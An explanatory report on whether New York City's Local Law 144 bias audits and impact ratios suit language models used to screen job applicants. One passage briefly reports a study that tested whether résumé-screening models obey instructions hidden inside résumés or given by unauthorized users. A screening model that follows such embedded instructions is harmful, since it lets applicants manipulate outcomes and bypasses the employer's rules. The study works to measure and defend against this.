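# Do mandated algorithmic bias audits fit general-purpose language models used in decisions?

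## What does a mandated bias audit test, and how do language models enter decisions?

An algorithmic bias audit checks software that helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or earlier medical treatment. The auditor compares the software's results for different groups, such as men and women. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

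The City Council passed the law in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and wrote it for narrow tools that score or sort candidates. Employers now also use general-purpose language models for this work. Companies train these models on broad text, not specifically for hiring, and the models do many tasks according to the instructions they receive. The instructions and the case at hand make up the prompt. Whether an audit designed for narrow scorers can capture how a prompted language model behaves depends a good deal on what the auditor measures.

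### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a manager puts an application aside because the applicant's name sounds Black. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral selects one protected group at a lower rate than another, regardless of intent. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff applies to both sexes but excludes more women than men.

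To show disparate treatment, an investigator has to find out why a particular person was turned down, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the outcomes (a correspondence test). An investigation of disparate impact can instead start by counting how many people in each group applied and how many were selected.

The usual way to measure disparate impact dates from August 1978, when four federal agencies issued common rules, published as the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work. The section on measurement, reprinted in a later edition of the federal code as the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), contains the four-fifths rule. If the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is below 80%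 of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies will generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. For example, if 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold, so the employer would need to explain the test.

The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. Under the same passage, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people. A low ratio isn't conclusive either, because the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* treats a procedure with adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer can justify it, normally with evidence of validity such as a study showing that test scores predict job performance. The federal government has since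 moved to withdraw the guidelines, but New York's rule still uses their arithmetic.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", roughly software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a hiring or promotion decision. An employer or employment agency that uses one must have a bias audit no more than a year old. The requirement applies even if the tool only screens people at an early stage and a manager makes the final choice. Under the 1978 guidelines, by contrast, federal agencies look at the whole selection process first and usually examine its parts only if the whole shows adverse impact.

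The auditor must be independent. This excludes anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or the vendor (the company that builds the product), or has a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and share the result with its customers, but the employer still has the legal duty.

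The employer then has to publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the employer need not offer one.

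A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Each day an employer uses a tool unlawfully is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate.

Most of what the auditor must do is division. For a tool that sorts candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The result is the impact ratio. In the city's own worked example 1,390 men applied and 667 moved forward, against 555 of 1,181 women:

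- selection rate for men: 667 ÷ 1,390 = 48.0%
- selection rate for women: 555 ÷ 1,181 = 47.0%
- impact ratio for women: 47.0 ÷ 48.0 = 0.979

The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and again for combinations of sex with race and ethnicity. The combinations can bring out gaps that the broad categories average away. In the city's example no single race or ethnic group falls below 0.84, but Native American and Alaska Native women, of whom there were 17, have a ratio of 0.789. (An auditor may leave so small a group out of the ratios, since it makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to give a reason and still report its numbers.)

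Some tools give each candidate a score and let the employer set the cutoff. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The city illustrates this with a "culture fit" score for 168 applicants. Three-quarters of the Hispanic men scored above the median and a quarter of the Asian women did, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33.

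These figures must normally come from historical data, the records of real candidates whom the tool assessed. Several employers may pool their records, even if they were hiring for different types of jobs. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city sets no threshold for statistical significance and no requirements for how test data is produced. It forbids auditors to infer a candidate's race or sex when the records lack it. Auditors count those candidates separately as unknowns and leave them out of the ratios.

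The law essentially requires employers to disclose the results of a fixed set of calculations, and a bad result has no consequence under it. The rule does not adopt the 0.80 ratio in the federal guidelines or set any other minimum, and the city confirms in its published FAQ that an employer need not take any specific action on an audit's findings. An employer could publish the 0.33 and keep using the tool, as long as it complied with the other laws against discrimination. The auditor also does not have to check whether the score predicts good work, which is the employer's main defence under the federal guidelines.

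### A trained scorer and a prompted model

*AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a proposal for screening résumés with language models, says that screening tools have used support vector machines and random forests. Both methods are statistical classifiers. A developer supplies past examples labelled good or bad, and the software fits a rule that makes predictions from a fixed list of features.

The best public account of such a scorer covers pymetrics, a vendor that assessed candidates on computer games instead of résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each applicant played 12 or 16 games, which measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50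 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant between 0 and 1. Applicants above 0.5 were labelled "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", though some clients preferred finer bands. The employer influenced the result mainly by choosing which employees to use as positive examples. A given classifier always gave the same gameplay the same score, so the researchers could rerun the software and calculate how each applicant would have fared at every other position.

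An employer can use a prompted language model without training it. A recruiter describes what the job needs in ordinary language, perhaps "three years of business-to-business sales, ideally in health care, and ignore career gaps", and the model applies that description to each résumé. If the recruiter later deletes the part about career gaps, new applicants are assessed differently from earlier ones, even though the model has not been retrained and the software has the same name. The same model can also return a number, a ranking, a yes or no, or a paragraph of prose, depending on what the recruiter requests.

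So knowing which model an employer uses tells an outsider little about how the employer screens people. The outsider also needs to know the version, the prompt, the settings, the résumé format, the cut-off and what a human does with the output, which together with the model make up the deployed configuration. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, treat a fully configured system as the thing to audit. They ran four language models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles through six decision interfaces. They also tested whether the system would follow instructions from users without the authority to change the screening rules, or instructions placed inside a résumé. Explicit permission rules and separating résumé text from instructions reduced this behavior, though the effect varied with the model and the context. Embedded instructions are hardly a problem with pymetrics, because a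 record of how someone played a game, unlike a résumé, cannot contain instructions to the software.

### Four routes into a decision

Language models most visibly enter decisions through a score or ranking inside a vendor's product. The recruiting software vendor Gem has a feature called AI Ranking, which uses a large language model to score résumés against criteria that the user defines, according to *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) by the auditing firm BABL AI. Gem's *AI Application Review* advertises a ranked list that gives a plain-language reason for each score and draws on the applicant's past dealings with the company as well as the résumé. BABL AI also audited a matching model from the vendor Eightfold and reports that it, by contrast, rates the match between a person and a position from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

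Other vendors leave just as much to the customer. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* explains that administrators with the right access can edit the criteria for each job. GoodTime's *Insights*, the documentation for another recruiting product, describes software that drafts criteria from the job description, lets recruiters adjust them, and labels each candidate Recommended, Review or Not Recommended.

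Employers can also write the prompt themselves. Hirevire, a small vendor of recorded interviews, lets customers describe the candidate they want in up to 200 characters and have the model run automatically on every new application. A recruiter can also paste a résumé and a question into an ordinary chatbot, without using a hiring product. It is hard to say how often recruiters do this, because it may leave no trace in the company's hiring software. Some indirect evidence comes from a US Census Bureau survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the results, finds that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks even though their firm has not formally adopted it.

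Language models can also influence decisions less visibly, through summaries. Hirevire's customers get the model's verdict on whether a response is a match, with a short text explaining it. A recruiter might also ask for a summary of each résumé with no verdict, and then decide alone. The model still affects the outcome, because its summary determines which facts about a candidate the recruiter sees first, or at all.

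The newest route is an agent, a system that carries out several steps of a task with little supervision. LinkedIn sells one called Hiring Assistant. According to Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn's Talent Solution*, the agent takes a job description and proposes required and preferred qualifications, which the recruiter can refine. It then searches for candidates, evaluates them against the list and explains its choices. Once the recruiter has agreed on what to look for, the agent works in the background and evaluates new applicants, according to ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Built an AI-Powered Hiring Assistant*. When LinkedIn introduced the agent, SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, reported that it could also revisit the employer's past applicants. Such an agent can exclude a person at several points, including the search, which happens before anyone has a score.

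### How many employers use AI to hire

Published figures for employers' use of AI in human resources range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, largely because they count different things. The most useful are probably those in SHRM's report *The State of AI in HR 2026*, which is based on a December 2025 survey of human-resources professionals. Of their organisations, 39% used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources. However, SHRM drew the respondents from its own panel, did not weight the answers, and gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

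Surveys of hiring managers produce much higher numbers, and several come from companies that sell help with résumés. In *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, Bramwell (2026) reported in March that 79% of 1,000 American hiring managers surveyed by Resume Genius, one of these companies, said their company used AI somewhere in hiring. A later survey by Resume Genius (2026) put the share at nearly nine in ten, although 19% picked "do not use AI" when asked whether they told candidates about it. Only 35% said they always told candidates.

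It is even less clear how much the software decides alone. In Bramwell's account of the first Resume Genius survey, AI mostly supports administrative and early-stage tasks. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from another résumé company that also polled 1,000 hiring managers, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. In WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), which summarizes a survey with the same headline figure, 65% of the managers said AI rejects applicants before a human sees them. Neither view of AI's role deserves much confidence without checking what happens to applications.

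The Census Bureau's survey is a useful check on the higher numbers because it is nationally representative. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from roughly 117,000 businesses, about 10% of those the bureau approached. Between November 2025 and January 2026, only 18% of firms used AI in any business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that four in five employers hire with AI. Large companies use AI more and presumably also have more hiring managers to answer surveys, which may explain part of the gap.

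Few of these figures separate language models from older software. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (McKelvey Connect, 2025) cites one that does. According to TestGorilla, a vendor of pre-employment tests, 21% of American organisations use generative AI to conduct at least initial interviews. These surveys give no comparable figure for employers that screen résumés with their own language-model prompts.

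### The assumptions behind the audit

New York's rules suit a tool that stays the same over time, because the auditor works from records of past use and the employer may then rely on the result for up to a year. The tool's output has to be a score or a category, or the auditor has no rate to calculate. The groups have to be known in advance, and candidates must have stated their sex, race and ethnicity so that the auditor can assign them to a group. One supplier also has to be able to take responsibility for the tool. In the city's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor records from several employers on the assumption that they all used the same tool.

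## Which uses of a language model does New York's audit law reach?

Local Law 144 requires an audit only when an employer's use of a language model meets every part of the law's definition. The definition doesn't list products but concerns what the software produces, what technique it uses and how heavily the employer relies on the result. The City of New York outlined it in the 2021 law, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, added the details in a rule that took effect in July 2023.

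### The parts of the definition

The law covers only software that issues "simplified output", meaning a prediction or a classification. The rule's examples are a score for a candidate's technical skills, a tag that assigns a skill or trait, a recommendation on whether to interview someone, and a list of candidates ordered by how well their cover letters match the job description. The law does not cover software that only translates or transcribes existing text, such as a program that converts a résumé from a PDF.

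The employer must also use the output to screen people. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's FAQ, limits screening to employees up for promotion and people who have applied for a specific position. An employer does not need an audit to use software that scans a bank of résumés, contacts potential candidates or invites applications. The job usually also needs a tie to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

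The rule narrows the law's phrase "substantially assist or replace" to three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone and considers nothing else;
- the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The weight test compares the model's output with each other criterion separately, which produces odd results. Suppose an employer bases 30% of a candidate's total on a model's score, 25% on an interview, 25% on a skills test and 20% on references. The law covers the tool because the score has the largest single weight, even though the other criteria make up 70% of the total. If another employer gives the score 40%, an interview 40% and references 20%, the law does not cover the tool, because the score only ties with the interview.

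DCWP's first draft of the rule, from September 2022, would have covered more uses because it also counted output used to "modify" other conclusions. The final rule kept "overrule" but dropped "modify". Under the draft, a recruiter who moved a candidate from "maybe" to "yes" after seeing a score would plausibly have met the test.

### Does a prompted model identify what matters?

The rest of the definition concerns technique. The law refers to machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics and artificial intelligence, and the rule gives that phrase its own meaning. A computer must at least partly determine which inputs count, how much each counts and, where relevant, the model's other parameters, in order to make the prediction or classification more accurate. A language model has to meet this definition, even though most people would already put it under at least two of the law's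 four terms.

The pymetrics classifiers fit this description well, because software worked out from examples how much each trait counted. A prompted model fits less clearly, because the recruiter states the criteria. An employer could argue that a person chose the inputs by writing the prompt and that the model only applied them. The employer could add that, because the developer trained the model to predict text, no computer adjusted anything to improve a judgment about candidates.

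The argument about the prompt is weak for most prompts. For example, "three years of business-to-business sales, ideally in health care" leaves open how much "ideally" is worth, whether two years at a well-known firm make up for the missing third, and whether a spelling mistake counts. The model's output reflects some answer to each of these questions, and no person supplied those answers. The rule's words "at least in part" seem to cover this. The employer's argument gets stronger as the prompt becomes more exact. If a recruiter writes that a nursing licence earns two points and each year on a ward earns one, up to five, a person has fixed nearly all the weights, and the model mostly reads the application and adds up the points.

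The argument about training is harder to dismiss because the rule ties the computer's role to the accuracy of the prediction or classification. On a literal reading, general training on text might not count. But then the law would cover a simple classifier trained on 50 employees and exempt a far more capable system that does the same job, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that names artificial intelligence. The drafting history also supports coverage. The September 2022 draft required developers to refine the inputs and parameters through cross-validation (checking a model on data held back from its training) or with separate training and testing data. Few recruiters do anything like this with a prompt, but DCWP dropped the requirement from the final rule, explaining that it had changed the definition "to expand its scope". So a prompted model that evaluates candidates probably meets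 this part of the definition, unless the prompt leaves it almost nothing to weigh.

No city document settles the point. The FAQ dates from June 2023 and does not mention language models or chatbots. The city's documents also show no sign that the definition changed in 2026. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official page for the rule, lists the version that took effect on July 5, 2023 and no later amendment, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still directs employers to that rule and the 2023 FAQ. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, not a change to the audit. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still cited the 2021 law as the one that regulates these tools.

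An official interpretation may not come soon. Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her department, DCWP, is not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had not received a significant number of complaints under the law. With few complaints, it has few occasions to rule on borderline cases.

### Five uses of a language model

Suppose a recruiter has a model rate each résumé from 1 to 5. The output is clearly a score, so coverage depends mainly on how the recruiter relies on it. If the recruiter interviews everyone with a 4 or 5 and rejects the rest, the law covers the tool (assuming the prompt leaves some weighing to the model), because the recruiter considers nothing else at that stage. If the score is one column beside years of experience and a test result, coverage depends on the weight given to each, which a recruiter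 who combines them by eye may not know.

A ranked shortlist is also simplified output, because the rule's definition includes rankings. The employer can argue that the ranking only sets the reading order and that a person judges every résumé on its merits. That argument holds if the person reads them all. A recruiter who starts at the top and stops after finding ten good candidates has passed over everyone lower down because of the ranking alone, without deciding to reject them. There is a strong argument that the law covers that use.

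A written summary with no score is probably outside the law, because a plain account of someone's career is not a prediction or a classification. The exclusion for translation and transcription tools doesn't clearly apply, though, because a summary leaves things out. A summary that includes a judgment is more likely to be covered. "Strong on Python, little experience of managing people" comes close to assigning a skill or trait to a candidate, which counts as a tag under the rule, and "a good fit for this role" is a prediction. Even a recruiter who asks for a neutral summary may get such phrases, and the employer could then be using simplified output. The law would still apply only if the recruiter relied on that output heavily enough.

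Whether the law covers informal use of a chatbot is arguable, and such use is very hard to detect. If a recruiter pastes in a résumé and asks whether to interview the person, the reply is a recommendation. The law defines a covered tool by what it does and how the employer uses it, so it does not exempt general-purpose products or tools that the employer never bought for hiring. A recruiter who simply follows the reply therefore seems to be using a covered tool, and the employer should have published an audit and given ten business days' notice. But the employer may not know about the conversation. It may also be unclear whether the employer "uses" a tool that one recruiter opened in a browser against company policy, and DCWP has published no answer.

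Recruiters can also ask a chatbot for general advice, such as whether a two-year gap in employment should worry them. The law doesn't cover this use, because the reply doesn't score or classify any candidate, but the advice could still affect every applicant with a gap. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of how language models respond to workplace questions, found that models consulted on topics including employment gaps and remote work consistently leaned to one side instead of summarizing the disagreement neutrally. They often rejected one position more strongly than they endorsed the other. The models also uniformly favored using AI in hiring, so *BiasLab* recommends that organizations not consult a model on whether to adopt it.

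The law most clearly covers an agent that rejects some applicants and forwards others to a recruiter. The agent sorts applicants into two classes, and no other factor plays any part for those it rejects. This remains true even if the recruiter has full discretion over the forwarded group. The law might not cover an agent that only applied fixed rules written by a person, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence, because a person would then have chosen both the input and its importance. An agent that screens applicants may also do other work that the law doesn't cover. For example, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant searches for people who have not applied. DCWP places this kind of outreach outside the audit requirement, even though a person whom the search passes over may never hear of the job.

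### How far people follow a recommendation

The tests of reliance make sense if a tool's bias matters much less once a person gives something else at least as much weight. Data & Society, a research institute, challenged this assumption in its comment on the proposed rule, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It argued that people still make the final decision in the vast majority of commercial systems, after the software has sorted and scored the applicants, so most scored applicants would have no protection. This somewhat understates the rule's reach, since using a score as a cut-off at an early stage is enough to bring a tool under the rule. But the objection is a good one for the common case where a recruiter looks at the score and the résumé together.

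One problem is that a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and how much candidates' scores on it vary. Suppose an interview counts for 70% and a model's score for 30%, both out of 100. If all the candidates score between 70 and 75 in the interview, it can separate their totals by at most 3.5 points. If the model's scores run from 20 to 90, they can separate the totals by 21 points. The model's scores largely determine the ranking, but the employer needs no audit because they have less weight than the interview.

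The other problem is that people may not know how much weight they give a recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 online participants in the United States. Each participant saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates, two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, were matched for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favor one group over the other.

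Participants first chose without recommendations, then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on the rates at which three real language models had favored white candidates in a screening simulation, and reversed those rates for the opposite bias. Across 1,526 usable decisions, the estimated probability that a participant would pick more white candidates than others was as follows.

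| Recommendations shown | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations when these were balanced or moderately biased. When the recommendations were completely one-sided, participants resisted slightly, but most still followed them. A few of the comparisons between moderate bias and no bias were not statistically significant.

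The most relevant result for New York's rule is that recommendations could influence even participants who thought little of them. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favor white candidates for high-status jobs after seeing recommendations for only non-white ones. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant shifted their choices by an average of 4% when completely one-sided advice matched racial stereotypes about the job, and by 49% when it went against them. An employer who asks its recruiters how much weight they give to a score, and reports the answer in good faith, could therefore easily be wrong about whether the law applies.

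The experiment probably overstates how much recruiters defer to a model in ordinary work. The participants were not professional recruiters, and no one's job depended on their choices. More importantly, the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie under time pressure. A recruiter might well ignore a model that recommended a clearly weaker candidate. Still, near-ties are common when many qualified people apply for one job, and the researchers chose the time limit to match real screening.

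Evidence from employers supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, asks whether a person has the authority, discretion and competence to change a decision before it takes effect. According to ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers it examined believed that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make fully automated decisions. New York's tests would cover such employers, but they would have to recognize this themselves, and some employers decide that they are not covered.

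*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) is more encouraging about human judgment. On a working recruitment platform, it compared recruiters' manual searches of a résumé database, automated matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the purely automated ones, and more deliberation by people led to fairer results. This is consistent with Wilson and colleagues, whose participants chose about evenly when they had no advice or balanced advice. Together the two studies suggest that a human step can reduce bias if the person has time to think and forms their own view. New York's tests include neither condition. A rule that exempts employers because a person is involved would need some evidence of what that person does, which an audit of the combined process could provide.

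### Would a wider definition catch spreadsheets?

Data & Society proposed a simpler definition that would cover any use of algorithmic scoring. Critics usually reply that this would also cover ordinary office software, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by test result or a database search box. Employers had practical reasons to worry about a broad definition. In a comment on the DCWP page, the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one fiscal year. It wrote that it needed data analytics to process them and that a ten-day wait before using a tool would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter, Mike Fetzer, wanted the city to drop "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the definition and keep only artificial intelligence and machine learning.

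The law lists spreadsheets, calculators and databases as examples of tools that do not support decisions or materially affect people, but a spreadsheet that ranks applicants does both. The definition's limit on technique excludes such a spreadsheet more reliably, because a person typed the formula and chose the weights. That limit would still exclude it if the city relaxed the tests of reliance, for example by restoring the words "or modify". Concern about covering spreadsheets is therefore a good reason to keep some limit on technique, but not to exempt a language model whose score counts for 40% of a decision.

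Search tools are a harder problem because some rank their results by a measure of relevance learned from data. A keyword filter that a recruiter sets up would stay outside the law. But if the law's test of reliance were looser, an employer that searched its own applicants with a ranking tool might need an audit. That may be the right result, since an applicant on the ninth page of results is in much the same position as one with a low score. A looser test would also cover many more employers, including small ones that keep no record of who was passed over in a search.

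Even if the law required less reliance on a tool's output, it would still not cover neutral written summaries, because they are not simplified output, however much a recruiter depends on them. To cover them, the city would have to extend the definition to include prose, and auditors would need a way to calculate a rate from prose.

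## What does an impact ratio show about a language model, and what does it hide?

When Local Law 144 covers an employer's use of a language model, the public learns about the model's bias mainly from a table of impact ratios. Each ratio is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The measure is crude, but it has important advantages for language models.

One is that it is cheap. The auditor needs only each candidate's group and outcome. The developer doesn't have to open up the model, and the auditor doesn't have to explain how it arrived at its output, which nobody can yet do fully for a large language model. Nor does anyone have to know which candidates would have done the job well. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, criticize the city's audit on many points, but they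 accept that this makes the ratio practical for tools already in use. (Both work for Eticas, a company that sells audits.)

The ratio also detects harm through proxies, meaning facts that correlate with race or sex. Even if an employer deletes the names from résumés, a model may still score candidates lower for the college they attended or the clubs they list. A correspondence test that changes only the name would miss this, but comparing outcomes reveals the gap whatever its cause. For instance, the games that pymetrics used to assess candidates contained no overt demographic information, and the vendor tried to remove bias from every model it built. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless found large racial gaps at some jobs by comparing selection rates, although they had to group the data differently from the vendor to see them.

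### Pooling different jobs

Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, and 200 Black and 200 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower group's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

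An audit of the pooled records would show perfect equality, even though one group is well below the four-fifths threshold at each job.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither job. Suppose a tool passes 60% of every group for job C and 20% for job D. If 300 of 400 white applicants apply for C, 300 of 400 Black applicants apply for D, and the rest apply for the other job, then 200 white and 120 Black applicants pass. The pooled ratio is 0.60, while the ratio at each job is 1.00. So a vendor's pooled ratio, whether good or poor, is not enough to tell whether its tool is fair.

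The best evidence on how much pooling hides in practice comes from the pymetrics records, which cover 3.4 million people and 1,746 positions. The tool was not a language model, and the records end in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the records and found that the tool had recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, well above the threshold and consistent with what pymetrics had published about itself.

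The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
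| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Further applications recommended if the group had matched the top group's rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the correction, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5% showed it on Asian applicants. The study's best-known figures, 26% and 15%, are often misdescribed. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives them as shares of applicants. In the paper they are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are higher.

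In these data, only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so the gaps did not cancel out as neatly as in the two-job example. Pooling seems to have hidden the problem mostly by diluting a minority of badly skewed jobs among many with small gaps. Sorting the jobs into broad occupational groups did little to reveal it, because the overall ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering. Gaps by sex were rare, but about half of the Black women in the data had applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women.

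About 60% of applicants in the study had not stated their race, so the researchers could not test many positions, and they expect that their counts are too low. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were and no record of what employers did with the recommendations. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

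Still, the result is a problem for New York's audit. The federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, but the city's worked example appears to merge several employers' records into one table. The researchers recommend that regulators ask for ratios by position instead. The city's calculations are only a minimum, so auditors can already add these ratios but don't have to. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the trade publication HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

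Pooling is probably at least as big a problem with prompted language models. A recruiter can write new criteria for every job, so the pooled records may mix results from dozens of prompts. The pymetrics study cannot confirm this, and the researchers warn that screening by games may differ from screening by résumé.

### The same people, rejected repeatedly

Separate ratios for each job would still miss the study's other main finding, because a ratio compares groups and does not follow individuals. More applicants got no recommendations than would be expected if each decision were independent of the others. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten pymetrics positions, 4% got none. That is only about 20 people, but the pattern also held for people who applied to fewer or more positions.

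For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what you would expect if the companies had decided independently. With pymetrics, part of the overlap in rejections arose because the vendor kept each person's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, and because 42 of its models served more than one company.

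The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939, each of whom passed at least 52 models. But an applicant choosing among plausible jobs would have needed to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A vendor could have an impact ratio of 1.00 for every job and still reject the same people each time. Employers who prompt the same few language models might also reject many of the same people, though the researchers did not test this.

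### Tied scores and the median

The city's scoring rate counts candidates who score above the median. With a finely graded score, about half of all candidates do. Language models often use only a few values, so a large share of candidates can score exactly at the median.

Suppose a model rates 100 people in each of two groups on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
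| 4 | 60 | 85 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 |

If the median score is 4, and 10% of group A and 5% of group B score above it, B has an impact ratio of 0.50, which looks like serious bias against B. But an employer who interviews everyone scoring at least 4 would interview 70% of A and 90% of B, which puts A at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.78. The audit has then identified the wrong group as disadvantaged, even though its arithmetic is correct.

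The rule has no provision for ties. In an extreme case, more than half of the candidates get the highest score that the model uses, so that score is the median and nobody is above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, and no ratio can be calculated.

Language models often bunch their scores this way when they grade things. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found that models allowed to give any whole number from 0 to 100 used only 33 to 37 different values. Four values (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of a DeepSeek model's scores. After weighting each value by how often it occurred, the study estimated that the 101-point scale worked like one with about 9 to 12 levels.

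*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. In one set of 15 essays, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications were coherent legal analysis. Someone who read only the justifications would have had no reason to suspect that the model was in effect sorting essays into pass and fail.

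The pattern also depends on the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models rating the political leaning of texts put between 44% and 67% of them in the middle category, depending on the scale, compared with 19% in the human labels. Rating résumés is a different task from grading essays or political texts, but if hiring scores bunch in a similar way, an employer that switches from a five-point to a ten-point scale could change its published ratios without changing whom it interviews.

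Even without ties, the median tests a tool at only one pass rate, 50%. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, written at the company Holistic AI, illustrate the problem with two groups that have the same average score but a different spread. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 50, but the standard deviations are 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer sets the cut-off at 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.20. An employer with hundreds of applicants and a handful of interview slots selects from the top of the distribution, and a ratio calculated at the median shows very little about selection there.

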